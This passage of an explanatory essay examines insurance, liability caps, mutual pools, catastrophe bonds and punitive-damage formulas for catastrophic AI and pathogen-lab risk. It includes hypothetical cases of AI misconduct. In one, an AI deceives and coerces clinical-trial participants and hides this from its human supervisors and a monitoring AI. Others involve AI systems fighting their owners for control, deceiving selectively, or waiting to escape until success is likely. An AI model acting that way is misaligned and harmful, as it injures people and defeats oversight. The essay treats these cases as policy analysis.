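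The exclusions may be hard to apply. EconoFact points out that an insurer may be unable to prove that AI played any part in a cyberattack. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach. Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so they have an interest in this argument, but the legal disputes over Covid-19 suggest the concern is reasonable.

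*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products, policy additions and exclusions. It finds that insurers explicitly cover some losses and exclude others, while older policies may still cover some that they don't mention. Product liability insurance might pay if an AI system injured someone, but not if it discriminated against job applicants or caused a purely financial loss, according to *Gallagher Re*, an account of a report by that reinsurance broker.

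The reinsurer Munich Re and start-ups such as Armilla and Corgi sell separate AI liability policies with limits between $2 million and $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. EconoFact says most of the new AI policies cover only specific risks, many of which older policies may already have covered.

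The largest developers want much more. Semafor reported that OpenAI might have as much as $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though people familiar with the policy disagreed about the amount. Even $300 million is a small fraction of the $20 billion that Trout thinks is the most a company could buy, and a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors over pirated books. Anthropic's insurance did not cover the whole settlement.

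Insurers are gaining experience with smaller harms. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes and copyright dominate the record, and businesses that merely use AI hardly appear in it yet. Such a record could help an insurer price a policy against copyright claims, but not one against a disaster at a frontier developer, because no past case resembles such a disaster. Lawsuits are also a biased sample of harms, since they leave out those for which nobody can sue.

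In a September 2026 CSIS paper, Gregory Allen proposes four policy measures to help build a strong US insurance market for AI, so that insurance would speed up AI adoption instead of slowing it. This is a different aim from making developers pay for the risks they impose on others. Insuring every hospital and law firm against chatbot mistakes would meet Allen's aim but might do nothing to make developers pay for those risks.

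Insurers removed hacking coverage from their standard policies and sold it separately as cyber insurance, and PYMNTS expects AI liability to develop in the same way. But cyber insurers still exclude or limit coverage for the most catastrophic attacks, so even a mature AI insurance market might not fully cover catastrophes.

### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the document that US companies must file before selling shares to the public. In it, the company warned that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic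 AI-related incident'*, 2026).

Companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus partly because investors may sue over an omission, and Anthropic's list runs to more than 90 pages. Still, the warning fits what brokers and insurers have said. It covers two separate problems, a lack of capacity and a lack of expertise. More capital would solve the first, but even an insurer with unlimited capital would need the expertise to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one.

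The filing also discloses that Anthropic has promised some other parties unlimited compensation, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). No policy with a fixed limit could fully cover such a promise.

### Cover for pathogen laboratories

A university or company laboratory that handles pandemic pathogens would normally rely on its institution's general liability policy. Government laboratories often have no commercial policy, because governments tend to pay for their own losses. Since Covid-19, many insurers have added exclusions for communicable diseases to their liability policies. A laboratory could therefore have a valid certificate of insurance for a policy that covers a fire or a visitor's broken leg but not an escaped virus. A law requiring insurance would be nearly useless unless it forbade this exclusion.

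An insurer willing to cover a laboratory escape could set a price without settling the dispute over how likely one is. Published estimates of the chance that a laboratory starts a pandemic imply expected claims on a $1 billion policy ranging from a few cents at most to $1.2 million a year. If the insurer set aside the full $1 billion for one laboratory, the capital would cost $50 million whichever estimate is right, so the laboratory would pay about the same under Fouchier's estimate as under Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

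If laboratories shared the capital, the probability of a pandemic would again have a noticeable effect on their premiums. A leak in one laboratory does not make a leak in another more likely, so their risks are closer to independent than those of AI developers. If the nearly 300 US laboratories that work with the most tightly regulated pathogens shared $1 billion of capital, each would pay about $170,000 a year for it. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic would add $100,000 to each laboratory's premium, while Fouchier's estimate would add almost nothing. The policy would compensate for 100 deaths at $10 million each.

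## Caps, pools and state cover for losses beyond private insurance

In 2022 the world's reinsurers had about $638 billion of capital to cover losses of every kind, from hurricanes to lawsuits. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the US alone $16 trillion, including the value of lost lives and health. Reinsurers have gained capital since 2022, but even double the 2022 amount would cover only about 8% of that loss.

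Congress faced a similar gap in the 1950s. Insurers could offer only $60 million of cover for a nuclear accident, and neither power companies nor their suppliers wanted to risk paying the rest. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to have cover and added $500 million from the federal government. It also set a liability cap, a legal limit on what a liable party must pay for one event, equal to the sum of the two. Congress has since replaced most of the government's money with money from the industry. In 2024 it extended the act to 2065.

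### How Price-Anderson would pay for an accident

The operator of a large US reactor must have as much liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million for each site. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurers that inspects and rates the sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that a site with one reactor pays an average of about $1.1 million a year. According to American Nuclear Insurers, the $500 million is a lifetime limit for the site, so each claim leaves less for the next one.

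If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay equal shares of the rest. They contribute nothing to this second layer until an accident happens.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| The site's own policy | Insurers | $500 million |
| Payments after an accident | Owners of all 95 reactors, up to $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
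| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners, up to $7.9 million each | $750 million |
| Above the cap | Nobody, unless Congress acts | No stated amount |

The cap is therefore about $16.3 billion. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) gives $15.35 billion before the surcharge because it counts 94 reactors, omitting a closed one in California that is still in the pool.

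A $10 billion accident would use up the site's policy, and the owners would then owe $100 million for each reactor. To avoid ruining them, the law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so victims might have to wait about four years for all of the money. Before the scheme could pay out more than 15% of its funds, a federal court would also have to approve a plan for whom to pay first.

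The operator owes the public nothing above the cap. Congress has promised to consider further relief, and its stated goal since 1988 has been "full and prompt compensation". But the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the act does not specify where the money would come from.

The second layer dates from 1975 and grew with each new reactor. In November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th reactor, the two private layers together passed the original $560 million and the federal guarantee for large reactors lapsed. The pool shrinks by $158 million with each reactor that leaves, and the number in operation fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020.

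Reactors below 100 megawatts don't belong to the pool. Their operators need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government pays for further damage up to a cap of $560 million. NuScale has designed a plant with six reactors of 77 megawatts each, or 462 megawatts in total, but the victims of an accident there could count on only about a thirtieth of the money available after an accident at a large reactor. Any scheme for AI that applied only to models above a certain size would leave a similar gap in cover.

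### Why the operator alone is liable

A company that sells a pump for a reactor could in principle face billions of dollars in claims if the pump failed. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the reactor's owner must assume all liability to the public instead. Suppliers have repeatedly told Congress that they would probably leave the industry without some limit on their liability, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the NRC to send to Congress.

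Making one party liable also increases the insurance available to pay for an accident. Suppose insurers are willing to lose $500 million on any one accident. If the operator, the reactor's designer and the pump's maker each needed a separate policy, insurers would have to split that amount among them, and much of it might be set aside for companies that turned out not to be liable. With one policy, the full $500 million is available whoever is at fault. For the same reason, ordinary US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

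Victims benefit because they know whom to sue. After a severe release, the operator must also give up most of its legal defences, although the NRC declined to classify Three Mile Island as one. At Pirbright, a rule making one organisation responsible for everything in the shared drains would have removed the uncertainty that ended the prosecution.

The drawback is that the pump's maker has less reason to be careful. A reactor operator can compensate by testing parts and choosing its suppliers. An AI developer has much less control over a bank that connects its model to a payment system.

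### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

The second layer has never had to pay. The largest claims so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers were ready to help by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. They advanced money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they had not spent. Insurers also paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages and settled a class action for economic losses. The farmers near Pirbright recovered nothing for losses of that kind.

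By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, insurers had paid about $71 million, of which $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses. Cleaning up the reactor took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly 14 times as much. The NRC then began requiring operators to insure against their own clean-up costs, now for at least $1.06 billion per site.

A serious nuclear accident is likely to destroy an expensive reactor, so its owner has a strong reason to prevent one whatever the liability cap. A developer whose model helped someone attack a power grid would still have its model and its data centres, though it might lose customers or its freedom to operate. A cap like Price-Anderson's would therefore reduce an AI developer's incentive to be careful more than it reduces a reactor owner's.

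Reactor owners also have a financial reason to monitor each other, because a company with ten reactors could owe about $1.7 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does much of this monitoring. It inspects plants and shares good practice among them. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the power companies, covers their clean-up costs and requires its members to join INPO.

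INPO's inspectors have real power, according to research that Trout summarises. When one power company ignored their warnings, INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. According to the same research, the industry's success came from peer pressure, a shared dependence on public trust and the constant threat of government action. The NRC was inspecting the same plants, so it is hard to say how much of the safety record is due to INPO.

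Premiums probably matter less. A site pays $1.1 million a year, so even a 20% discount would save it only $220,000. That premium is 0.22% of the policy limit, while insurers quoted Trout 6% to 10% for AI.

### What the cap is worth

Critics of Price-Anderson call the cap a subsidy because nuclear companies do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of compensation that ordinary lawsuits might not provide.

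The size of the subsidy depends on how likely those accidents are. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates that reactor operators had submitted when renewing their licences. In the most extreme accidents the operators considered, the estimated economic cost outside the plant ranged from $6 billion to $56.8 billion. The worst of these would exceed the cap by about $40.5 billion. If a reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the expected harm above the cap would be about $405,000 a year. With a 1 in 10,000 chance, it would be about $4 million.

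Published estimates differ at least as much. The Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 a year per reactor in 2008, while the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated about $22 million in 1990.

All of these figures are far below the price of private cover. If investors set aside $40.5 billion to cover a single reactor and wanted an extra 5% a year for the risk, the owner would have to pay them about $2 billion a year. So even if the subsidy is small compared with the value of a reactor's electricity, the reactor could be impossible to finance without it.

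The second layer avoids most of this cost because nobody sets the money aside. Keeping the $15 billion ready would cost the owners, at the same 5%, about $7.9 million a year for each reactor, seven times the average premium for a single-reactor site. However, some owners might be unable to pay when payment is due. Arceneaux and colleagues found that the companies they studied could afford $20 million to $50 million a year, but that smaller companies and those with several reactors might struggle to pay more than $50 million.

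### Unlimited liability in Japan

Japan does not cap a reactor operator's liability, but it requires only 120 billion yen of insurance or other security, about $1.5 billion at the 2011 exchange rate. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant, and three reactors released radioactive material. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion, which is 60 times the required security. Arceneaux and colleagues put the accident's total damages at more than $200 billion.

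The plant's owner, TEPCO, could not have paid this without going bankrupt. The government created a fund to lend it the money, required Japan's other nuclear companies to contribute, and took control of TEPCO in 2012. Victims received far more than the security would have covered, but taxpayers had to provide or guarantee much of the money in the meantime.

After the accident, Japan in effect created a version of the American second layer, but too late to give the other companies a reason to watch TEPCO. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a US accident involving three reactors at one site would be capped at about $47.8 billion. That is roughly half of the public damages at Fukushima.

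Unlimited liability has some value because it puts all of the operator's assets at risk. Germany and Switzerland impose it on nuclear operators, and require €2.5 billion and €1.2 billion of security, respectively, for a nuclear power plant. France caps liability at €700 million, so its operators have the most legal protection of the three, though a court could not collect more from a German or Swiss operator than the operator owned.

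### A liability cap for AI developers

Trout's 2024 proposal for AI copies three features of nuclear law: strict liability for the developer, no liability for anyone else, and a cap on what the developer owes. The rules would apply to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. A statute might define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or the target, such as critical infrastructure. The developer could still argue that the claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or had failed to limit it.

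Under Trout's proposal, developers would have to carry insurance and pay premiums in advance. After a disaster, the insurer would pay damages first, then the developer, up to a cap. Trout does not set the cap but suggests that raising it far above about $200 billion would achieve little. He argues that a cap well above a company's assets does not reduce its incentive to prevent harm.

That is true of a start-up, but a developer with $300 billion of assets could lose all of it under unlimited liability and only $200 billion under the cap. Insurance could not make up the difference, because nobody sells that much cover.

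Trout also says that a higher cap would only make developers do less, without making them more careful. But strict liability is partly meant to make people do less, as when the laboratory dropped its two least valuable experiments. Trout's better argument is that frontier AI could benefit many people who never pay the developer, so premiums high enough to stop the work might do more harm than good.

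Trout would make the developer solely liable because users have less influence over a model's actions as it becomes more autonomous. Weil's rule could make several companies in the supply chain liable, which gives customers more reason to be careful, but Trout's is cheaper to insure.

### State cover with a fee for each training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes state cover for AI disasters too large for any private insurer. Developers training models above a certain size would have to join a state programme and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover their liability for these disasters.

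The US government once charged nuclear operators for its guarantee too, but it set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so an operator could reduce it only by building a smaller plant. Trout wants the fee to reflect the risk. A government agency would estimate the harm from each type of disaster, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. If a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm and a training run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing it, the fee would be $100 million.

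Developers would want to understate the danger, and other experts might not take the survey seriously, so Trout would base respondents' pay on a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 30% of experts say the risk is above 1 in 10,000 when the group expected 20%, those experts earn a bonus. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do, so they can expect to earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most others do too.

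A bonus might not outweigh a $100 million fee, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating what it owes. Each developer would then have a reason to exaggerate the risk for its rivals, and all of them would have a reason to agree privately on low answers. He proposes heavy fines for collusion and rewards for people who report it.

Even if everyone answered honestly, their estimates could differ as much as those of Fouchier and his critics. The survey could not resolve such a disagreement, and the fee would still depend on how officials combined the answers.

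The fee could also repeat the nuclear mistake. Trout recommends basing it on the computing power used in training, adjusted for software efficiency. Unless the experts also assessed each developer separately, a careless company would pay the same as a careful one that trained a model of the same size.

The fees would help pay for safety research under a formula called quadratic financing. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government adds money so that a project's total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each give $1 million to a project, it receives $16 million in all, whereas a project that gets $4 million from one developer receives only that $4 million. The formula directs more government money to research that several companies find useful, which each would otherwise leave to its rivals to fund.

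The fee can reflect harm above any cap, even human extinction, as can the official charge that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed for research grants. Trout likens the fee to a pollution tax.

### An insurer owned by AI companies

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies, with their own money at stake. Dattani and Rune Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs Trout, so all three have an interest in a larger market for AI insurance.

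The mutual would enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and fund shared research. Dattani argues that lawsuits are a poor substitute for such reviews because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

The members of a mutual pay premiums in advance and share its losses, so a claim against one leaves less money for the others. The mutual can pay only what its members have contributed or promised to add after a loss. Matching the second layer of Price-Anderson would be much harder for AI companies because there are so few. Five developers would have to promise $3 billion each to raise $15 billion, and several might face claims at once.

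Competition is another problem. Power companies mostly serve different regions, so they lose little by showing each other how they run a plant. AI developers compete directly and may not want a rival's engineers to examine their failures. They might also agree on standards that suit existing members and are hard for newcomers to meet. But like the nuclear industry, AI developers depend on public trust, and since the incidents of 2026 they have faced a real threat of government action.

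A related proposal in Lawfare would make the sharing compulsory. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier companies would be jointly liable for the rest. US insurers similarly contribute to state funds that pay the customers of a failed insurer. If a company with $1 billion of assets did $21 billion of damage and four rivals split the remaining $20 billion equally, each would owe $5 billion.

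Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes how making developers share the cost of each other's accidents could lead them to share safety tools. This approach would not depend on regulators knowing which precautions to require. However, careful and careless companies would pay the same amount for a rival's disaster. A company's share could also bankrupt it unless there were a limit like the one Price-Anderson sets for each reactor.

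### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors, who lose some or all of it if a defined disaster occurs. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes using them for AI risks.

A developer would set up a separate company to hold the investors' money in safe assets, and would pay the investors a yearly return. If a disaster met the conditions in the contract, the money would go toward compensation. Otherwise the investors would get it back when the bond expired. Because the money is set aside from the start, compensation would not depend on whether the developer or an insurer could still pay.

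Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want to be paid for that loss plus four to six times as much, because nobody can estimate the risk well. The developer would then pay 10% to 14% of the bond's value each year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the cover could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

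To encourage safety, developers with better ratings on an independent index would pay less. The saving would be modest at first. A developer paying $10 million a year at a 14% rate would have about $71 million of cover. If a better rating reduced its rate to 10%, it would save just under $3 million a year, not enough to justify the $5 million spent on security in the earlier example. A law requiring much larger bonds would strengthen the incentive.

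The contract must also define a payout trigger, the event that makes the bond pay. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a certain amount of computing power, would release the money sooner but might not match the harm. This mismatch has delayed or prevented payments on some other disaster bonds. A third option is to pay when losses across the industry pass a set total. Nobody would then need to prove which developer was responsible, but each developer would have less reason to prevent its own accidents.

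Hurricane bonds appeal to investors partly because storms rarely affect their other investments. But an AI disaster that caused losses on AI catastrophe bonds would probably also reduce the value of technology shares. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this by betting against those shares, though this would make the bonds more expensive to hold.

### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Who pays, and when | Up to what sum | Incentive above that sum |
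|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | Operators pay premiums yearly; all reactor owners pay after a large accident | $16.3 billion | Loss of the reactor, and the NRC's powers |
| Trout's liability cap | Developers pay premiums yearly; insurer and developer pay after a disaster | A cap of perhaps $200 billion | None from liability |
| Trout's state cover | Developers pay a fee before each training run; the state pays victims | No fixed limit | The fee can include the whole expected harm |
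| AI mutual | Member companies, in advance and perhaps again after a loss | What members have paid in or promised | Only the mutual's standards and the members' reputations |
| AI catastrophe bonds | Developers pay investors yearly; investors' money goes to victims | $350 million to $500 million at first | Indirect, if better ratings require precautions that also prevent larger disasters |

These arrangements could work together. A mutual might pay for the first few billion dollars of damage, for instance, and the state might cover anything worse in return for a fee. The people who know the technology best would then be responsible for the private layer, but not for losses too large for them to pay. As in the nuclear case, the government could reduce its share as the private layers grew. Trout recommends that any state scheme for AI either expire or gradually hand over responsibility in this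 way.

A nuclear-style pool may suit pathogen laboratories better than AI developers, because there are more laboratories and their risks are less closely linked. If each of the nearly 300 US laboratories that handle the most tightly regulated pathogens promised to pay $10 million after an accident at any one of them, they could raise about $3 billion without setting any of it aside beforehand. Many might need their university or the government to guarantee the promise, and the money would compensate for only about 300 deaths at $10 million each.

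For laboratories that do government work, the Department of Energy's arrangement with the contractors who run its nuclear sites is a closer precedent. The department covers all their liability up to $16.6 billion per accident. It can fine them for breaking safety rules, but a nonprofit contractor's fines cannot exceed its management fee. Contractors' staff can also be prosecuted for deliberate violations. Taxpayers pay for an accident, and the contractor's incentive to prevent one depends mostly on how well the department supervises it.

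## Damages for near misses as a charge for harms no court could compensate

Under Trout's plan for state cover, officials would charge AI developers in advance for disasters too large for any insurer. Weil would have courts collect a similar charge after a smaller accident, because nobody could collect full damages after the disaster itself. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI plausibly comes from such disasters. If so, a developer could pay every enforceable judgment in full and still bear only a small part of the risk it creates.

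Weil gave Filan the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. Its expected profit is $50 billion. At $10 million a life, the expected harm to the eight billion people alive is $80 billion, but neither a court nor a liability insurer would charge the company for it.

### The usual multiplier for punitive damages

Economists have a standard rule for injurers who sometimes escape liability. The law and economics scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which the injurer does not pay. If H is the harm and q is the chance that a court makes the injurer pay, total damages should be:

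H / q

Suppose each leak from a laboratory does £1 million of damage, but victims can trace only one leak in four to its source. When they do trace a leak, the court should award £4 million, of which £3 million is punitive. The laboratory then pays an average of £1 million per leak, equal to the harm. The award does not depend on the laboratory's wealth or on whether it acted maliciously.

The rule fails for extinction because q is zero, so no court could ever award the damages. Weil would therefore have courts award them when an accident does limited harm but comes from the same underlying danger.

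### Weil's formula

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and can't recruit enough volunteers honestly. It deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors and a second AI that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that catastrophe is $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, this would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

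In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), Weil gives a general formula for the punitive damages, S, that one plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that no court could compensate. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is the total ordinary damages the developer's conduct could be expected to cause, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share. EP measures how closely the catastrophic risk is linked to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1, and if they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

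Suppose a model causes two accidents that each do $10 million of damage, and N is $2 billion. EP is 1 for the first accident, in which the model deceived its supervisors, and 0.2 for the second, in which it made an arithmetic error. The average EP is 0.6, so punitive damages would be about $1.67 billion for the first accident and about $330 million for the second.

The formula can produce enormous awards when accidents are rare. Consider a developer whose work has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm that no court could compensate. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If accidents that reveal the danger happen once in 1,000 years, a court would have to award $100 billion in punitive damages for each one to make the developer pay $100 million a year on average. If each accident did $50 million of ordinary damage, the punitive damages would be 2,000 times the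 compensation.

Weil is inconsistent about how to allow for this rarity. He defines CT as expected harm, which in this example is $50,000 a year. But he also says a jury could find CT by adding up the harm the system has actually done, which is $50 million. The award would then be only $100 million, and the developer would expect to pay $100,000 a year, a thousandth of the harm. The clinical trial example has the same problem unless the accident was certain to happen. If it had a one in ten chance, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. The first definition makes the scheme work because it divides by the chance of paying, as Polinsky and Shavell's rule does.

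### Awards too large to pay

An award of $100 billion is five times the most insurance that Trout thinks any company could buy. Weil designed near-miss damages to get around the inability to pay, but they run into it again if near misses are rare. The table shows what a developer with $20 billion of assets and insurance would expect to pay for the same $100 million a year of catastrophic risk:

| How often a near miss leads to a lawsuit | Punitive damages needed each time | Average yearly payment |
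|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Once in 100 years | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Once in 1,000 years | $100 billion | $20 million |
| Once in 10,000 years | $1 trillion | $2 million |

The incidents of 2026 suggest that some kinds of AI near miss happen much more often than once in 1,000 years. However, a near miss like the false murder tip that Anthropic's agent sent to the Philadelphia police would lead to little or no award, because the formula multiplies the plaintiff's own damages.

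Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with the amount rising as their models gained dangerous capabilities. A developer that could get neither insurance nor enough capital from investors could not deploy its model. His paper assumed that losses of up to $1 trillion might be insurable. He told Filan that courts should begin with a much lower threshold and raise it for a developer that showed it had more cover. With a $100 billion policy, for example, only the risk of harm above $100 billion would count towards punitive damages.

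Compulsory insurance would help most with small developers, but it can't provide more cover than insurers are able to sell. Some US states, including California and New York, bar insurers from paying punitive damages, so a mandate might need a statute allowing them to.

### Hanson's "foom liability"

Before Weil, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler scheme in a blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" refers to a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly, its values change, its owners notice too late to stop it, and it kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people are. He wanted a policy that would help a great deal if the risk was high and impose little burden if it was low.

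Hanson argues that this scenario requires so many things to go wrong that partial versions should be much more common. For instance, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or it might escape its owners' control but be unable to do much damage. Owners who had to pay heavily for these events would try to prevent them, which Hanson expects would also make the full catastrophe less likely.

He would make owners strictly liable, because nobody knows what proper care would be, and require them to have insurance if the damages might exceed their wealth. The damages, D, would be:

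D = (M + H) × Fⁿ

H is the harm to the victims. Legislators would choose M, a fixed sum above zero, and F, a multiplier above one. The exponent n is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it had a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner was negligent in monitoring it
- its values had changed greatly
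- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property from someone other than its owner

Suppose M is $1 million and F is 4. The clinical trial did $10 million of harm and met two of the conditions, because the AI acted as an agent and deceived people, so the developer would owe $176 million. If the jury also found negligent monitoring and a wide range of tasks, the developer would owe $2.8 billion. An accident that did the same harm and met all eight conditions would cost about $721 billion, which is more than any developer could insure.

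Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the scenario, said he could see the rule helping if enforced worldwide. *foom liability*, a response on the forum LessWrong, describes an initial impression of the proposal as nearly a total ban on advanced AI. It then supports the idea as a modest improvement on any likely pause, with the most ambitious laboratories insuring against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

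Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil told Filan that it would limit discretion less than it seems to, because many of the conditions are matters of degree. For example, a system is arguably improving itself if its developer uses it to write some of the code for the next one, and with F at 4, a court that agreed would quadruple the damages. Weil also sees no good reason to weight every condition equally. Two of them, acting as an agent and handling a wide range of tasks, now describe most frontier models, so they would raise nearly every award without distinguishing the dangerous cases.

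An advantage of Hanson's formula is that a jury would not have to estimate the probability of extinction. Legislators would still need some view of it to choose M and F, but they would set these once, before any accident. Filan suggested finding a simple rule that approximates Weil's formula and is easier to apply. Weil liked the idea, but thought that a legislature would have to enact such a rule and that nobody yet knows how to write one.

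### Removing the warnings without removing the danger

A developer could respond to either scheme by preventing small accidents without reducing the larger risk. For example, it might train a model not to tell the kinds of lies that lead to lawsuits, but the model might still deceive people when more was at stake. The developer would then pay less, and the public would lose the warnings that small accidents provide. Weil accepts that this could happen and calls it a Goodhart problem, after the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it.

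In theory, Weil's formula deals with much of this problem. If the developer in the earlier example halved the number of near misses without making a catastrophe less likely, each award would double to $200 billion, and the developer would still expect to pay $100 million a year. But this works only if it can pay the full award. If it had only $20 billion, halving the near misses would halve its expected payment from $20 million to $10 million a year. Weil recognises that a developer that eliminated near misses would pay nothing. Hanson's formula doesn't adjust for how rare near misses are, so halving them would always halve the expected payments.

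Weil's main reply is that juries should weight EP heavily, so that the largest awards follow accidents whose prevention would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. This would help if only some accidents were closely linked to that risk. If the cheapest fix for every kind of accident were superficial, all accidents would have the same weight and EP would make no difference.

Developers might also hide accidents, or avoid looking for them. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that any liability for damages discourages companies from investigating and disclosing the harm they cause. This is especially worrying for AI, because society relies on developers to discover the risks. Near-miss damages would make the temptation far stronger, since an accident that would otherwise cost the developer $50 million could cost it $100 billion.

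Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer harmed someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, and also when a developer failed to employ independent investigators. These damages would make concealment riskier, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability could fully correct the incentive to conceal and wants regulators or outside experts to check what developers are doing. A developer facing ruin might also take greater risks before the judgment, because it would have little left to lose and would need a great deal of money to survive.

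There may also be no warnings to suppress. Hanson assumes that an AI that tries to take control will often fail visibly, but a system capable enough to escape might also be capable enough to wait until it was likely to succeed. Weil told Filan that the scheme does not need many near misses, only a high probability of one before the catastrophe, and that expecting to pay could be enough on its own. A system might also reveal itself early because it had only a short-term goal, such as finishing the drug trial.

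Weil concedes that developers may still take too much risk if they and their insurers are confident that near misses are unlikely. He hopes that compulsory insurance would restrain developers who wrongly dismiss the chance of a near miss. This would work only if the insurer disagreed with the developer, because an insurer that also expected no lawsuits would have no reason to charge for the risk.

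### Asking a jury for a tiny probability

Weil suggests that specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research could help juries estimate N. For each route to catastrophe, they would estimate the chance that the model was capable of it and the chance that a capable model would take it. If those chances were 10% and 1 in 10,000, and the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, that route would add $100 million to N. The total would be a minimum, since the evaluators might miss some routes.

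The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the developer trained or deployed the model. Weil says the accident can help evaluators choose which routes to study but should not change their estimates of the probabilities. Jurors who had just heard how an AI deceived 100 patients might find that instruction hard to follow.

Trout expects courts to improvise their estimates, which would vary widely and leave out much of what experts know. He thinks the resulting awards would be such a noisy signal that developers might prefer to spend money on good lawyers instead of safety. He also doubts that anyone will find many accidents that are reliably correlated with catastrophe.

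Weil answers that every policy on catastrophic AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, and that juries make theirs later than regulators do, after a particular system has failed in a particular way. This is a fair reply to those who prefer regulation, but it answers Trout less well, since he would base the state's fee on a regular survey of experts. If a developer could go bankrupt, jurors' errors also would not cancel out as Weil expects. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion and juries are equally likely to award nothing or $20 billion. A developer with $10 billion would then pay only $5 billion on average.

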